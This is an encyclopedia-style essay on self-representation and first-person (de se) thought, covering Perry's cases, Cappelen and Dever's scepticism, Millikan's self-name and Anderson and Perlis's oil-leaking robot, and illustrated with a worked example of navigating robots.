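# Self-representation without self-recognition: when a system represents where it is but not that it is itself

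## Representing oneself and knowing that it is oneself

In the philosophy of mind and language, self-representation is a system's representation of itself. A representation is a state that carries information about something, serves as a guide to it, and can be wrong about it. A person's memory of where she left the car is a representation, and so is the number in a robot's controller that stands for the robot's distance from a wall. Some representations are about the person or machine that has them. Philosophers disagree about what more it takes for such a state to count as self-representation, and in particular about whether the system must register that the thing represented is itself. They call registering this self-awareness or self-consciousness, meaning awareness of oneself as oneself, and a person can represent himself without it.

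The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach (1914) told the older story in a footnote to *The Analysis of Sensations*. Tired after a night on the train, he climbed into an omnibus just as another man seemed to appear at the far end. Mach thought the man looked like a shabby schoolteacher, but he was seeing himself in a large mirror. In his youth, he had disliked a face he saw in profile in the street, then found that it was his own, reflected by two angled mirrors at a shop.

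On the omnibus, Mach represented a particular man as shabby. The man was real, and after such a night he probably was shabby. Light from Mach's own body had caused the impression, so there is a good sense in which he was thinking about himself. But he put the man at the wrong end of the bus and did not realise who it was. When he did realise, he could keep the judgement "shabby" but had to apply it to himself instead of a stranger. Mach comments that he evidently knew the look of his class better than his own, but he does not report doing anything about his appearance.

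In the other story, the realisation changed what the man did. *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), by the American philosopher John Perry, describes how he followed a trail of sugar on a supermarket floor, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Perry pushed his cart up the aisle on one side of a tall counter and back down the other. The trail grew thicker with each lap, but he got no closer to the shopper. When he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, he stopped following the trail and rearranged the sack.

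Perry correctly believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He later came to believe something he would express as "I am making a mess". He argues that nobody can restate this new belief without "I" and still explain why he stopped. A belief that John Perry was making a mess would explain his stopping only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which uses "I" again. A belief that de Gaulle was making a mess would have explained it equally well if he had also believed "I am de Gaulle". A fuller description has the same problem. Perry might have thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, but he would also have had to believe that *he* was that philosopher. The description might not even have fitted him, if he had forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different shop, but he would still have been making a mess.

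Some philosophers doubt that the story reveals anything special about "I". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017), Cappelen and Dever hold that cases like this one show only that we cannot swap one name of a thing for another when explaining an action. That is true of names generally. If a man wants to meet Mark Twain, his belief that Samuel Clemens lives next door does not explain why he knocks there, unless he knows that Clemens is Twain. The parallel is fair up to a point, but we can state what Twain's admirer needs to know with two ordinary names, whereas the identity Perry misses in the supermarket always seems to have "I" on one side. The objection also does not dispute that Perry lacked something during the chase that he had afterwards.

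A person can know a great deal about himself without knowing that he is the person those facts describe. Perry (1977), in *Frege on Demonstratives*, gives an extreme example. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the library at Stanford, reads his own biography and a detailed description of the library. However many such facts he learns, he will not know who or where he is until he is ready to say that this place is aisle five, floor six, of the Main Library, and that he is Rudolf Lingens. The facts in the books are the same as before, but he can now apply them to himself and use the description of the library to work out which way to walk.

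Even before then, Lingens had some awareness of himself. Perry (2023) points out how much self-awareness an amnesiac war hero called Elwood would retain. Elwood feels hungry and knows who is hungry. He knows whose mouth the food has to go into, and whose arms will move when he decides to put it there. Presumably the same is true of Lingens among the bookshelves. He has plenty of thoughts he would express with "I" and a great deal of information about Rudolf Lingens, but he does not know that the information is about him.

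### Thoughts about oneself, de re and de se

Philosophers mark this difference with the terms *de re* ("about the thing") and *de se* ("about oneself"), the second of which is David Lewis's. A de re thought is about a particular object, however the thinker picks it out, so one can have a de re thought about oneself without realising that it is about oneself. A de se thought is about oneself as oneself, and the thinker would normally express it with "I". Someone who looks at an old photograph of herself as a child and thinks "that child looks cold", without realising who the child is, has a de re thought about herself but not a de se one.

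In a variant of Perry's supermarket story, mirrors at the ends of the counter show him a reflection of a reflection of himself pushing his cart, and he takes it for the messy shopper going up the other aisle. He points and says, truly, "he is making a mess". His belief is about the right man, John Perry, and attributes the right property to him, but Perry doesn't realize that he is that man. He speeds up to catch him, and the reflection speeds up too, whereas the de se belief "I am making a mess" would lead him to stop.

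English tends to hide this distinction. When Perry is chasing his reflection, "Perry believes that he is making a mess" is true if "he" merely picks out the man the belief is about. It is false if the sentence means that Perry would say "I am making a mess". Hector-Neri Castañeda, whose work in the 1960s set off much of this discussion, wrote "he\*" for the stronger reading, which ordinary English can express with "he himself". If Perry believes that the man in the mirror is making a mess, and that man is Perry, then Perry believes this of Perry. It does not follow that Perry believes that he himself is making a mess. The reverse inference does hold, at least on Perry's view, because whoever believes that he himself is making a mess also believes it of the person he is. On that view, de se thought is therefore a special case of de re thought about oneself.

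Indexicals are words such as "I", "here", "now" and "yesterday", whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. On the standard account, from David Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1977), "I" always refers to the speaker or writer who produces it, whatever that person believes about who he is. Perry's example is a man called Heimson who thinks he is David Hume and says to himself, "I wrote the *Treatise*". By Kaplan's rule, Heimson has referred to Heimson and said something false, though the same words were true when Hume thought them.

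Kaplan uses such cases to distinguish two senses of "meaning". The *content* of a sentence on an occasion is what the speaker says with it, and this is what is true or false. The *character* of a sentence is the rule that determines its content in each context. Hume and Heimson use a sentence with one character to express two contents. Sentences with different characters can also have the same content. Suppose Kaplan sees, reflected in a window, a man whose trousers seem to be on fire. He may think "his pants are on fire" or "my pants are on fire", and if the man is Kaplan, both thoughts have the same content, but he will act differently depending on which one he has. Kaplan also quotes Perry's case of two people who both believe that a particular one of them is about to be attacked by a bear. The one in danger rolls up in a ball, and the other runs for help.

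Perry draws the corresponding distinction within the mind, between what a person believes and the state he is in when he believes it. All well-meaning shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" share a state that leads each of them to look in his own cart, but each believes that a different person is making a mess. In the mirror story, Perry believes the same thing of the same man before and after he realizes that the man is himself, but his state changes. On this account, de se thought is special because of how one thinks of oneself, and it requires no extra fact about the world.

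### Place, occupant and self

Perry grouped beliefs about who one is with beliefs about where one is and what time it is, and called them all "locating beliefs". They are usually illustrated with a map. Lingens has a perfectly good map but cannot tell where on it to put the arrow marked "you are here". The illustration is helpful, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) warns that location in this sense is not only geographical. Perry could have told anyone which aisle of the supermarket he was in, but he failed to identify himself among the people who might be spilling sugar.

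The term "self-location" conflates three things: representing the place where one is, representing the thing that is there, and representing that thing as oneself.

Another of Perry's examples illustrates all three. The author of a hiker's guide to the Desolation Wilderness is standing beside Gilmore Lake and wants to get out. He knows the best route from Gilmore Lake, but he stays where he is because he cannot tell whether the lake in front of him is Gilmore Lake, Clyde Lake or Eagle Lake. He represents in detail the place where he happens to be. Suppose we extend Perry's story so that a ranger reports over the radio that a lone hiker is standing at Gilmore Lake. The author believes the ranger, so he now also represents the occupant of the place, who is in fact himself. He still has no reason to start walking until he realizes that *he* is the hiker in the report and can therefore take the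 route in his book.

People do not all acquire these in the same order. Mach represented the occupant roughly correctly but put him in the wrong place. Kaplan imagines a kidnapped heiress locked in the boot of a car. She has no idea where she is or what time it is, and thinks "it is quiet here now". Her "here" still refers to the right place. She thinks of it as the place she is in but cannot find it on any map, which is the reverse of the hiker's problem.

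The case of the heiress also raises the question of whether thinking of a place as *here* already involves a thought of oneself. Perry found it plausible that the other indexicals reduce to "I" and "now", so that "that is Gilmore Lake" means something like "what I see now in front of me is Gilmore Lake". If that is right for every creature that can find its way about, then anything that treats a place as here also represents itself. Otherwise, a creature or a machine might know where things are from here, and act on that knowledge, without representing itself. People are poor test cases because adults who think "here" can nearly always think "I" as well. Simple machines are better because one can specify exactly what information they contain and what it does.

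### Four robots

Imagine five robots, R1 to R5, on a flat floor under a ceiling camera. The camera lists their positions in metres east and north of one corner of a marked square. R3 is at (2,3) and has to reach a goal at (5,7). Its motors can move it any given distance east and north (a negative number means west or south), so the direction it faces doesn't matter.

A robot works out its route by subtracting its own position from the goal's. If the robot is at (2,3) and the goal is at (5,7), the displacement is (5,7) − (2,3) = (3,4), or three metres east and four north, and the straight-line distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres. The result is right only if the robot uses the entry for its own position. The table shows the displacement each entry gives, and where R3 would end up if it drove that displacement from where it stands.

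| Entry | Position | Displacement to goal | Distance | R3 would end at | Misses goal by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | (1,6) | (4,1) | 4.1 | (6,4) | 3.2 |
| R2 | (6,1) | (−1,6) | 6.1 | (1,9) | 4.5 |
| R3 | (2,3) | (3,4) | 5 | (5,7) | 0 |
| R4 | (5,2) | (0,5) | 5 | (2,8) | 3.2 |
| R5 | (8,3) | (−3,4) | 5 | (−1,7) | 6 |

If R3 is at *P*, the goal is at *G*, and R3 uses the entry of a robot at *Q*, it ends at *P* + (*G* − *Q*). It misses the goal by *P* − *Q*, the gap between itself and the robot it has, in effect, mistaken itself for. Knowing only the distance would not help, since three of the five entries give the same distance.

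There are four ways to build R3, and they differ in what information reaches it and what it does with that information.

The first robot receives the whole list, but nothing marks which entry is its own. The list contains the label "R3" along with four others, and nothing inside the robot connects that label with its own wheels. If asked for the position of R3, it would answer correctly. It can also work out all five displacements, but if it drove one of them at random, it would reach the goal one time in five. Its situation is something like that of Lingens with the biography, except that Lingens also knows whose legs will move when he decides to walk. If all five robots received the identical list, none could work out from it alone which displacement to drive.

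In the second robot, an engineer has wired the steering to the R3 line. The circuit subtracts whatever numbers appear there from the goal and drives the robot by the difference, so it gets to (5,7) every time. The engineer matched the line to the body. If she moved the circuit unchanged into R5, that robot would drive (3,4) from (8,3) and finish at (11,7), six metres from the goal. The wiring also covers only position, so if the message "R3's battery is low" were added to the list, the second robot would carry on as before.

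The third robot receives only its own position, (2,3), with no name attached. It subtracts this from the position of its destination and drives (3,4). It doesn't need to pick out its own entry, because it has no list of others to confuse it with. If the sensor drifts and reads (2,4), the robot will drive (3,3) and stop a metre short. But it cannot take itself for somebody else, as Mach and Perry did, because no state it can get into is about anybody else's position.

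The fourth robot starts like the first, with the full list and no mark on it. It drives one metre east and compares the list before and after. The R3 entry has changed from (2,3) to (3,3), and the others have stayed the same. (If R5 had happened to roll a metre east at the same moment, another trial move in a different direction would probably have shown which entry was the robot's own.) The robot links the R3 entry to its own motors, recalculates from the new position, and drives (2,4). From then on it treats everything it learns about R3 as being about itself. It heads for the charger when the message about the low battery arrives, and it slows down if someone reports a loose wheel on R3.

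The fourth robot has arguably found out which one it is, as Perry did in the supermarket. A sceptic could answer that it has only connected a line of data to a set of wheels, as the engineer did for the second robot, and that it makes no difference who makes the connection. The reply would have to be that it matters how the connection arose, or how much information it carries, since the second robot's connection covers one pair of numbers and the fourth's covers anything the machine can learn about R3. One could also ask why a machine should need a name for itself to count as knowing which one it is, when the third robot gets where it is going without one.

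All four have or can have accurate information about where R3 is, and three of them use it to reach the goal. Which of them represent themselves?

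## The view that referring to oneself is enough

On the least demanding view, a system represents itself whenever it represents something that is in fact itself. "Self" then works as it does in "self-inflicted". A man who shoots at a burglar in the dark and hits his own foot has a self-inflicted wound, even though he was aiming at the burglar. Likewise, Mach represented himself on the omnibus, because the shabby man he saw was Mach. He was not aware of himself as himself, but on this view self-representation does not require that.

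This answer requires only a general theory of representation. Whatever makes the label "R5" stand for R5 also makes "R3" stand for R3, and it would be odd if "R3" stopped doing so once someone loaded the list into R3 itself. A stricter answer also risks circularity. If we also required the robot to register that it is R3, that would presumably be one more representation of the robot, and we would have to explain what makes that one a self-representation in the stricter sense. There may be a good explanation, perhaps in terms of what the extra representation does, but the minimal view doesn't need one.

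### What a marker refers to

On causal accounts, a marker refers to whatever the right kind of causal chain connects it to. Saul Kripke's account of names is the best-known example. Parents name a baby, other people pick up the name from them, and a much later speaker refers to that person even if most of what she believes about him is false. The chain is shorter for a sensor. The R3 entry in the robots' list changes because R3's body moves under the camera, so the entry is about R3.

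A crude causal account has trouble explaining mistakes. Suppose the camera confuses two robots and writes R5's position, (8,3), on the R3 line. If an entry were about whatever caused it, this one would be about R5 and would be correct. In accounts based on function, a marker represents what it has the job of tracking, which avoids this result. The engineers added the R3 line so that anyone reading it could find R3. When R5's position appears there, the line is still about R3 and is wrong. In animals, such jobs can come from natural selection instead of an engineer.

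On both kinds of account, the first robot represents its own position, even though nothing in its list marks the R3 entry as its own. R3's body causes the entry, the entry's function is to give R3's position, and it is wrong if R3 is somewhere else. The robot also uses the entry as a guide, since it looks there to answer questions about R3. None of this depends on who reads the list.

### Ten metres from me

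The minimal view fits well with a purely referential theory of content, which philosophers call Russellian after Bertrand Russell. On such a theory, the content of a thought consists of the things and properties it is about, and the way the thinker picks them out makes no difference. We can write the content of "the tree is ten metres from R3" as an ordered list:

⟨being ten metres from, the tree, R3⟩

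If R3 could say "the tree is ten metres from me", the word "me" would contribute R3, and the list would be the same. Speaks (2009), in *Russellianism and self-representation*, makes the same point using himself as the example. A Russellian cannot distinguish between representing a tree as a certain distance from *me* and representing it as that distance from Jeff Speaks. On this view, the first robot's calculation that the goal is five metres from R3 has the same content as the thought that a fully self-aware robot in the same spot would express with "me".

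Speaks also discusses an objection from Christopher Peacocke. Someone can see a man in a mirror with a book to his right and fail to realise that the man is himself. On the Russellian view, this person visually represents the book as being to the right of himself, which is not how it looks to him. Speaks adds that the person would also be representing himself as some distance away from himself, though it doesn't look to him as if he is in two places. Speaks does not consider this a decisive counterexample, but he thinks Russellians would be better off with another account of how we perceive things in relation to ourselves. The objection is most troublesome for those who hold that what an experience represents determines what it is like, and less so for a claim about what is on a robot's list.

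A referential theory must also explain what people in different places have in common. *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (Miguel Ángel Sebastián, Belgrade Philosophical Annual, 2022) describes two listeners, John and Berit, who each hear the same kind of sound on the left. On such a theory, their experiences have different contents, because one concerns John's left and the other Berit's. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reply that the listeners have a *relation* in common, in that each hears the sound as coming from their own left. Sebastián thinks this is not enough, because if two experiences can be exactly alike for the people who have them, they should share some content.

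### One thing under two names

Cappelen and Dever are the best-known sceptics about the first person. They object that Perry's story shows only something that is true of names generally. This objection is easiest to follow in a longer example.

Suppose Ann goes to the airport to meet Jones, whom she has never seen. She wants to greet Jones and believes that Jones is in the arrivals hall. She also sees a man in a grey coat and believes that he is in the arrivals hall. The man is Jones, but she doesn't know this, so she stays where she is. Then she reads the tag on his suitcase, realises that he is Jones, and walks over to shake his hand. Her earlier beliefs would not have explained the handshake without this new one, but in forming it she learned nothing new about who she is.

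According to Cappelen and Dever, the sugar trail has the same structure. In their version, which Torre and Weber quote in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, Perry is looking for Clark Kent to tell him he is making a mess. He keeps passing Superman. When he realises that Superman is Clark Kent, he stops searching and tells Superman to clean up. As in the original, his behaviour changes with his belief, but the identity he was missing, "Superman is Clark Kent", has a name on both sides. Philosophers have studied such cases since Gottlob Frege asked how it can be news that Hesperus, the evening star, is Phosphorus, the morning star.

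Ofra Magidor, who calls the special status of de se thought a myth, makes the same argument about Lingens in the library. He could read a book containing every truth about Hesperus and still not know whether Phosphorus is a planet. Magidor argues that if this ignorance does not call for a new kind of content, neither does his ignorance about himself. On the sceptical position, as Morgan (2023) explains it, first-person thoughts are like the mammals native to Wyoming or France, which have important things in common, but only those that all mammals share.

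Stokke separates two claims that people often conflate: that intentional action requires de se thought, and that de se thought requires a change to the usual theory of belief and desire. Among the sceptics, Cappelen and Dever reject both. Magidor mainly targets the second, especially David Lewis's proposal that the objects of belief are possible worlds with an individual and a time marked in them, rather than possible worlds alone. None of these sceptics denies that people have beliefs they would express with "I", and their arguments do not imply that the first robot is self-aware. If action does not require self-awareness, a system that acts and refers to itself may still lack it.

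### Robbie and the book

Cappelen and Dever's own robot, Robbie, illustrates this. *Action Without the First Person Perspective* (2017) describes how he combines satellite positioning with sight and hearing to build a map of the world centred on the middle of the earth. Robbie appears on the map under the label "R". To put a book on a table, his program finds the book nearest to R, closes the gap between R and the book, brings Robbie's limbs into contact with it, and moves it. The designers then add goals, which are maps of how the world should be, so that Robbie no longer needs commands. Cappelen and Dever write that Robbie represents himself, but "only as one object among many in the world". He can put the book on the table without in any sense knowing which object he is.

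Robbie's program connects "R" to Robbie's own motors, so one might suspect that the designers have given Robbie a first-person belief without noticing. Cappelen and Dever answer that this is true only if "first-personal" means "whatever is enough to produce action", which would make the claim that action needs first-person beliefs true by definition and uninteresting. This reply is fair to someone who has no independent account of the first person. But the connection is real, and the first robot lacks it, so Robbie is closer to the second robot, whose engineer wired the steering to the R3 line.

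Cappelen and Dever treat human action in the same way. François believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François will be safe if he ducks under the table. They think this fully explains why he ducks. José Luis Bermúdez objects that François could have these beliefs and this desire and still not duck, if he also believed that he was not François. In their review of his book *Understanding 'I'*, Cappelen and Dever (2017) reply that explanations of action assume normal conditions. Alex picks up a glass because she is thirsty and believes there is water in it. She would leave it alone if she believed that lifting it would cause everyone on earth to be tortured, but nobody thinks that a full explanation of why she picks it up has to mention her views on torture.

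This works reasonably well for people, who are rarely confused about who they are. It doesn't work for the first robot, whose normal condition is to have no link between "R3" and its own wheels. If we explained its behaviour as Cappelen and Dever explain François's, we would predict that it drives to the goal, but it has no way to determine how far or in which direction to drive.

The same review also argues more generally that bringing two objects together is usually easier if one knows where they are relative to each other. One's own body is often one of the two, but it has no special status. To open a refrigerator, one needs to know the position of one's hand more than one's own position. The robots' subtraction partly supports this argument, since it treats the goal's coordinates and R3's in the same way, but it cannot determine which entry to use.

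### Two hikers and a bear

Perry's bear case is harder for the sceptics, because nobody in it is confused about an identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the hikers John and David. Both believe that a bear is attacking John and that David is watching, and we can suppose that they agree on every other relevant fact about John, David and the bear. Yet John curls up and David runs for help. In the airport case, we can point to something that Ann does not yet know, but neither hiker is missing such a fact, so we can't explain their different actions by saying that someone failed to connect two names for the same person.

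Cappelen and Dever explain the difference by what each man can do. Both have a reason to make John curl up, but only John can do it directly. Cappelen and Dever call the set of things a person can do an action inventory. On their account, an intention leads to action when it matches something in the inventory. They offer this as one way action could work, not as a theory of how it always does.

Dilip Ninan objects that both men can curl up, but only one does. The reply is that we can classify actions in many ways and should not expect people with the same beliefs and desires to act alike under every classification. For example, no one expects David to perform "an action performed by John". Cappelen and Dever predict a match only between people who also have the same actions available to them.

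Stephan Torre describes a case in which two people have the same available actions. David's trousers are on fire, and Susan's brain, unknown to her, has a wireless connection to David's muscles. David drops and rolls. Susan could make him do so and has every reason to, but she runs for the extinguisher instead. Cappelen and Dever reply that people can use an ability without knowing they have it. An exhausted runner, for example, can finish a race that she is convinced she cannot finish. They argue that if David also lacks the belief that he can drop and roll, he and Susan have all the same attitudes, including first-personal ones, and still act differently, so first-person belief cannot explain the difference.

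This last step looks wrong. David still believes that his own trousers are on fire, and Susan does not believe that hers are, so their first-personal attitudes differ. Cappelen and Dever's better suggestion is that people act through habits, and Susan is not in the habit of moving David's limbs. That may well be right. But if each person's beliefs about one particular body have a standing connection to that body's muscles, some philosophers would say that this connection makes those beliefs first-personal.

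### Are puzzles about "I" puzzles about identity?

Torre and Weber argue that the supermarket case and its Superman version differ in two ways. The first is in what other people can share. In the Superman version, another shopper could have all of Perry's beliefs about Superman and Clark Kent, make the same mistake, and later make the same discovery. In the supermarket case, a shopper who has been watching Perry spill sugar can't share his discovery that he himself is making a mess. She would be wrong to think "I am making a mess", and she already knows that he is making one.

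The second difference is in how the confusion could end. Lingens could overcome his ignorance about Phosphorus by reading one more book, if it recorded that the bright object in the evening sky and the bright object in the morning sky are the same planet, but he could not learn that he is Lingens from any further book of that kind. Torre and Weber imagine two people, only one of whom has a certain feature, who start with no knowledge and receive the same complete account of the objective facts. Since both have the same evidence, it would be odd if one could rightly conclude "I have it" and the other "I don't". The five robots are in this position when they all receive the same unmarked list.

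They concede that ordinary puzzles about identity often involve the first person too. Someone who thinks of Hesperus as "the bright thing I see in the evening" also needs to know something about himself before an astronomy book can help him. But they can separate identity puzzles from first-person ones with an artificial case, in which one name stands for whoever proved the completeness of first-order logic and another for whoever proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Someone who doesn't know that Kurt Gödel did both might take the first to be a woman and the second a man. This mistake is about identity and doesn't involve "I". The bear case does involve "I", but nobody in it is mistaken about identity.

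I-thoughts therefore do seem to need something that having two names for one thing does not provide. This counts against the sceptics' claim that the usual theory of belief needs no change, but not against the minimal view of self-representation. I-thoughts involve thinking of oneself *as* oneself, which the minimal view does not require.

Perry now claims less than many of his critics suppose. In his contribution to the Belgrade Philosophical Annual, he describes Jane, who tells her office-mate Fred that a meeting starts at noon. When she sees that it is almost noon, she rushes out, saying that the meeting starts *now*. Both remarks give the same starting time, but Jane needs the word "now" to explain to Fred why she is leaving. Perry says he never meant that she needed a mental counterpart of "now" to have the belief that made her leave. In his view, an animal can learn from perception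 what is going on around it without having an inner word for itself.

In *Demystifying the Myth*, de Ponte explains that Perry uses indexicals to present the puzzle, not to solve it. She adds that the sceptics' parallels cover only half of his cases. A story about Superman can reproduce the supermarket case, where Perry believes one thing in two ways. There is no Superman version of the case where Hume and the deluded Heimson believe two different things in the same way.

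There is also some doubt about whether "I" is the best test case for this argument. In *Temporal indexicals are essential*, Morgan holds that intentional action clearly requires thoughts about what is happening now, but that whether it requires "I"-thoughts is an open question. If he is right, Cappelen and Dever are wrong about indexicals in general but could still be right about the first person.

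### Verdict on the four robots

On the minimal view, the first robot represents itself because its list contains a marker for R3, the marker can be right or wrong about R3, and the robot is R3. The robot cannot tell which entry is its own, but on this view that shows only that it lacks self-awareness.

The second robot represents itself in the same way and to the same degree as the first. The engineer's wiring changes what the R3 entry does, but not what it refers to.

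The fourth robot already represented itself before it made its trial move. The move only gave it a way to use what it knew about R3. Anyone who thinks self-representation begins with what the robot discovered by moving will think the minimal view attributes self-representation too readily.

The third robot is a difficult case for this view because it has no marker for itself, only the reading (2,3). One could say that the reading as a whole is about R3, since R3's body causes it and it is wrong if R3 is elsewhere. But Cappelen and Dever warn against assuming that an agent must represent everything its success depends on. To catch a fly ball, a fielder has to run so that a certain rate of change stays constant, but he doesn't need to represent that rate. By the same reasoning, the third robot succeeds only if the reading gives R3's position, but nothing in the robot has to stand for R3. If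 self-representation requires a marker, the third robot reaches the goal without representing itself, while the first robot represents itself but can only guess which way to drive.

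## The view that the tie to action makes the difference

The first robot has an accurate entry for R3 but cannot use it to reach the goal. On a second view, the entry is therefore not a self-representation. The view holds that a representation of a system becomes a *self*-representation by guiding what the system does to itself and, on most versions, by also collecting what the system learns about itself. Philosophers call such theories functionalist because they define a mental state by its causes and effects. On a functionalist theory, a man could have two mental files that refer to him and contain the same facts, yet only one might be his representation of himself.

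### Millikan's name for herself

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan, in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, agrees with Perry that if a bear were after her, she would need to know more than that it was after Ruth Millikan. If she had amnesia, she could believe that and stay where she was. But she thinks philosophers have misdescribed what she would be missing. In her view, it is a mental name for herself, which she writes "@RM" and calls her active self-name. She may have other mental names for the same woman, but only @RM connects directly to her abilities. If she is in a cell and a kindly guard tells her that the trigger for the door is under her left index finger, she can press it without having to find or see the finger.

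Millikan argues that @RM is not an indexical. An audience has to work out from the context who a spoken or written "I" refers to. Suppose Alvin sends a postcard from Barcelona that reads "I am leaving for a few days in Rome". He signs it so that the reader knows who wrote it. His signature does not tell her where he is in relation to her, which she would need to know to do something to him. In Millikan's own thinking, by contrast, @RM always refers to Millikan, and she never has to check whose head it is in. She can combine the thoughts "@RM is hungry" and "@RM has a sandwich" because the same name occurs in both, as she could with two thoughts about Iris Murdoch.

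An opponent could suggest that everyone uses the same mental symbol, which refers to whoever is using it. Millikan replies that this symbol would be an indexical only for God or a brain-reader, who would have to keep different people's thoughts apart. This reply is not decisive, since a symbol might refer by the rule "whoever is thinking this" even if the thinker never has to apply the rule. But her main point would still hold, because a symbol that referred by this rule would not get anyone out of a bear's way unless it was connected to the person's legs.

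### Perry's file

Perry's own theory is similar. In *Self-notions* (1990), he argues that the beliefs we express with "I" differ from other beliefs that happen to be about us because they involve a self-notion. This is a kind of mental file that collects information gained in ways that normally tell a person about himself, and drives actions of kinds that normally affect the person who performs them.

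Perry's *The Self* (1998) illustrates both jobs with Mach on the omnibus. If Mach had wondered whether the shabby schoolteacher had lint on his vest, he would have had to walk down the bus and look. To find out whether he himself had lint on his vest, he only had to lower his head. He could then have removed it by sweeping his hand down his front, a movement that each of us can use to clean only our own vest.

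A person can learn the same fact in either way. In *On Knowing Who I Am* (2023), Perry contrasts feeling a bit of lettuce between his teeth with hearing about it from his wife. What he learns with his tongue belongs to what he calls his *primitive* self-notion, which contains only information gained in normally self-informative ways. Most adults also add information from other sources to their self-notions, but only if they know how those sources identify them. Perry imagines reading a list of the library's worst borrowers and marvelling at the record of card number 1234567, without realising that the card is his.

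One can keep a lasting file under "I" but not under "here" because, as Perry points out, different places are *here* at different times, while a person is only ever identical with one person. On Tuesday, in Tokyo, Perry correctly thinks that Japanese is the official language here. On Friday, in Palo Alto, he correctly thinks that Senator Stanford used to live near here. He would be wrong to conclude that Senator Stanford used to live near a place where Japanese is the official language, but he can safely combine what he learns about himself on different days.

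Van Leeuwen (2012), in *Perry on Self-Knowledge*, shows how the two jobs identify the right file. Jean Valjean, the convict in *Les Misérables*, hears that prisoner 24601 is going into solitary confinement. He has forgotten that this is his own number, so he merely thinks that 24601 is unfortunate. He has two files about himself, one for 24601 and another called V. When he sees a fence or has a toothache, he adds "facing a fence" or the toothache to V. If he wants V to have a drink and there is a cup nearby, he lifts it to his own lips, but wanting 24601 to eat well does not make him put food in his own mouth. V is therefore his self-notion. When he remembers his number and links the files, he may hide a bottle of water under his shirt.

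### A robot with an oil leak

Two researchers at the University of Maryland, Anderson and Perlis, in *The roots of self-awareness*, worked the idea out in more detail for an imaginary robot called JP-B4. It is leaking oil and should take itself to the repair shop. It has a store of sentences that serve as its beliefs, and two rules. Anything that is leaking oil needs repair, and if something needs repair and is not at the shop, the robot must get it there. It does this with a procedure that has three steps:

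1. Find the robot with the given name.
2. Grab it.
3. Tow it to the repair shop.

Suppose the sentence "I am leaking oil" enters the store. The procedure treats "I" as one more name, so JP-B4 sets off to find, grab and tow a robot called "I", and probably reports that it cannot find one. Anderson and Perlis point out that such a robot would be easy to build. Having an inner "I" is therefore not enough, even though the sentence looks like exactly the belief that Perry lacked in the supermarket.

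They then change the procedure. If the name is "JP-B4", the robot drives to the shop. For any other name, it finds, grabs and tows that robot as before. They also give JP-B4 perfect command of English pronouns. When its store contains "JP-B4 is leaking oil", it says "I am leaking oil". When another robot says "I am tired", it records that the speaker is tired. The table shows what each stored sentence leads to under the two procedures.

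| Sentence in the store | Original procedure | Procedure with the check for "JP-B4" |
|---|---|---|
| "I am leaking oil" | Looks for a robot called "I" to tow | Looks for a robot called "I" to tow |
| "JP-B4 is leaking oil" | Looks for a robot called "JP-B4" to tow | Drives to the shop |
| "KQ-C5 is leaking oil" | Finds KQ-C5 and tows it | Finds KQ-C5 and tows it |

Only one combination gets JP-B4 repaired, and it does not involve an inner "I". The robot needs "I" when it talks, but internally its own name plays the role that "I" seemed to play for Perry. The spelling doesn't matter, because the engineers could have written the check for "I" instead, and then "I" would have been the special symbol.

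Nor does "JP-B4" stand out by how much the robot knows under that name. Its file on KQ-C5 could be richer and more accurate than its file on itself. Anderson and Perlis propose that a token, meaning an internal symbol, is a self-representation for JP-B4 if it meets three conditions:

1. JP-B4 represents something with the token.
2. The token is a representation of JP-B4.
3. Whenever JP-B4 acts on something, and the token stands for the object in the description under which it acts, the action is in fact directed at JP-B4.

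The phrase "the description under which it acts" is needed because one can do something to a person without thinking of him under every description that is true of him. Oedipus killed his father, but he set out to kill an old man who had insulted him. For JP-B4, the description is the instruction the robot is carrying out, and the token has to occur in that instruction.

Perry's description of himself as the only bearded philosopher in the market meets the first two conditions, because he thinks with it and it is about him. It fails the third. If he decides to stop the only bearded philosopher in the market, he walks faster down the aisle. If he decided to shave that man and saw him in a mirror, he would presumably put the shaving cream on the glass. Anderson and Perlis heard from a rehabilitation centre in Annapolis that some patients with brain damage do this when told to put cream on their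 own faces. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates what failing the third condition would look like.

The condition needs to be stricter in one respect. Once Perry realises that he *is* the only bearded philosopher in the market, his decision to stop that man will lead him to stop his own cart, so the description will meet the condition. But it does so only because he also believes "I am that philosopher". To pick out the token on which the others depend, the condition has to require a connection to action that does not rely on a further belief of this kind.

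### Filing without identification

JP-B4 can act on the sentence "JP-B4 is leaking oil", but we still need to explain how it comes to have that sentence. Suppose the robot looks down and sees oil running down a metal torso. To file this under "JP-B4", it seems to need the information that the torso is JP-B4's. It might know that JP-B4's torso is green and see that this one is green, but then it must already have filed "green" under "JP-B4", which raises the same question. If every piece of information about oneself depended on an identification, one could never acquire the first piece.

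Anderson and Perlis conclude that some information must arrive already labelled. A sensor in JP-B4's elbow measures the angle of that elbow and no other, so the engineers can have its readings written straight into the file "JP-B4" without the robot having to identify whose elbow is bent. A satellite receiver that gives only the robot's own position can work the same way.

A camera is harder because it shows many objects, so they suggest a rule based on the robot's coordinates. A robot that has to reach things needs to know where they are relative to itself, so engineers usually put the robot at the origin, the zero point of its coordinates. For R3, this means subtracting (2,3) from every position on the floor. The goal moves to (3,4), R5 to (6,0) and R1 to (−1,3), while R3 stays at (0,0) wherever it drives. The rule is to file anything the camera shows about the object at the origin under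 the robot's own token. If the camera shows oil dripping from the object at (0,0), R3 records the leak as its own.

The rule works only if the robot knows how its camera is mounted on its body. If the camera can turn, the robot also needs to know which way the camera is pointing, which is also information about itself. Much of the body will also be out of view. Anderson and Perlis solve both problems with joint sensors, which give JP-B4 the positions of its camera and limbs. It can then treat the whole region its body occupies as its own, and record oil seen at its elbow under "JP-B4" without having to recognise the elbow. If the robot had a skin, it would need a map of its entire surface. A signal that damage detector 5x9Wz had gone off might help a technician with a chart, but the robot could not bandage the spot unless it knew where the detector was.

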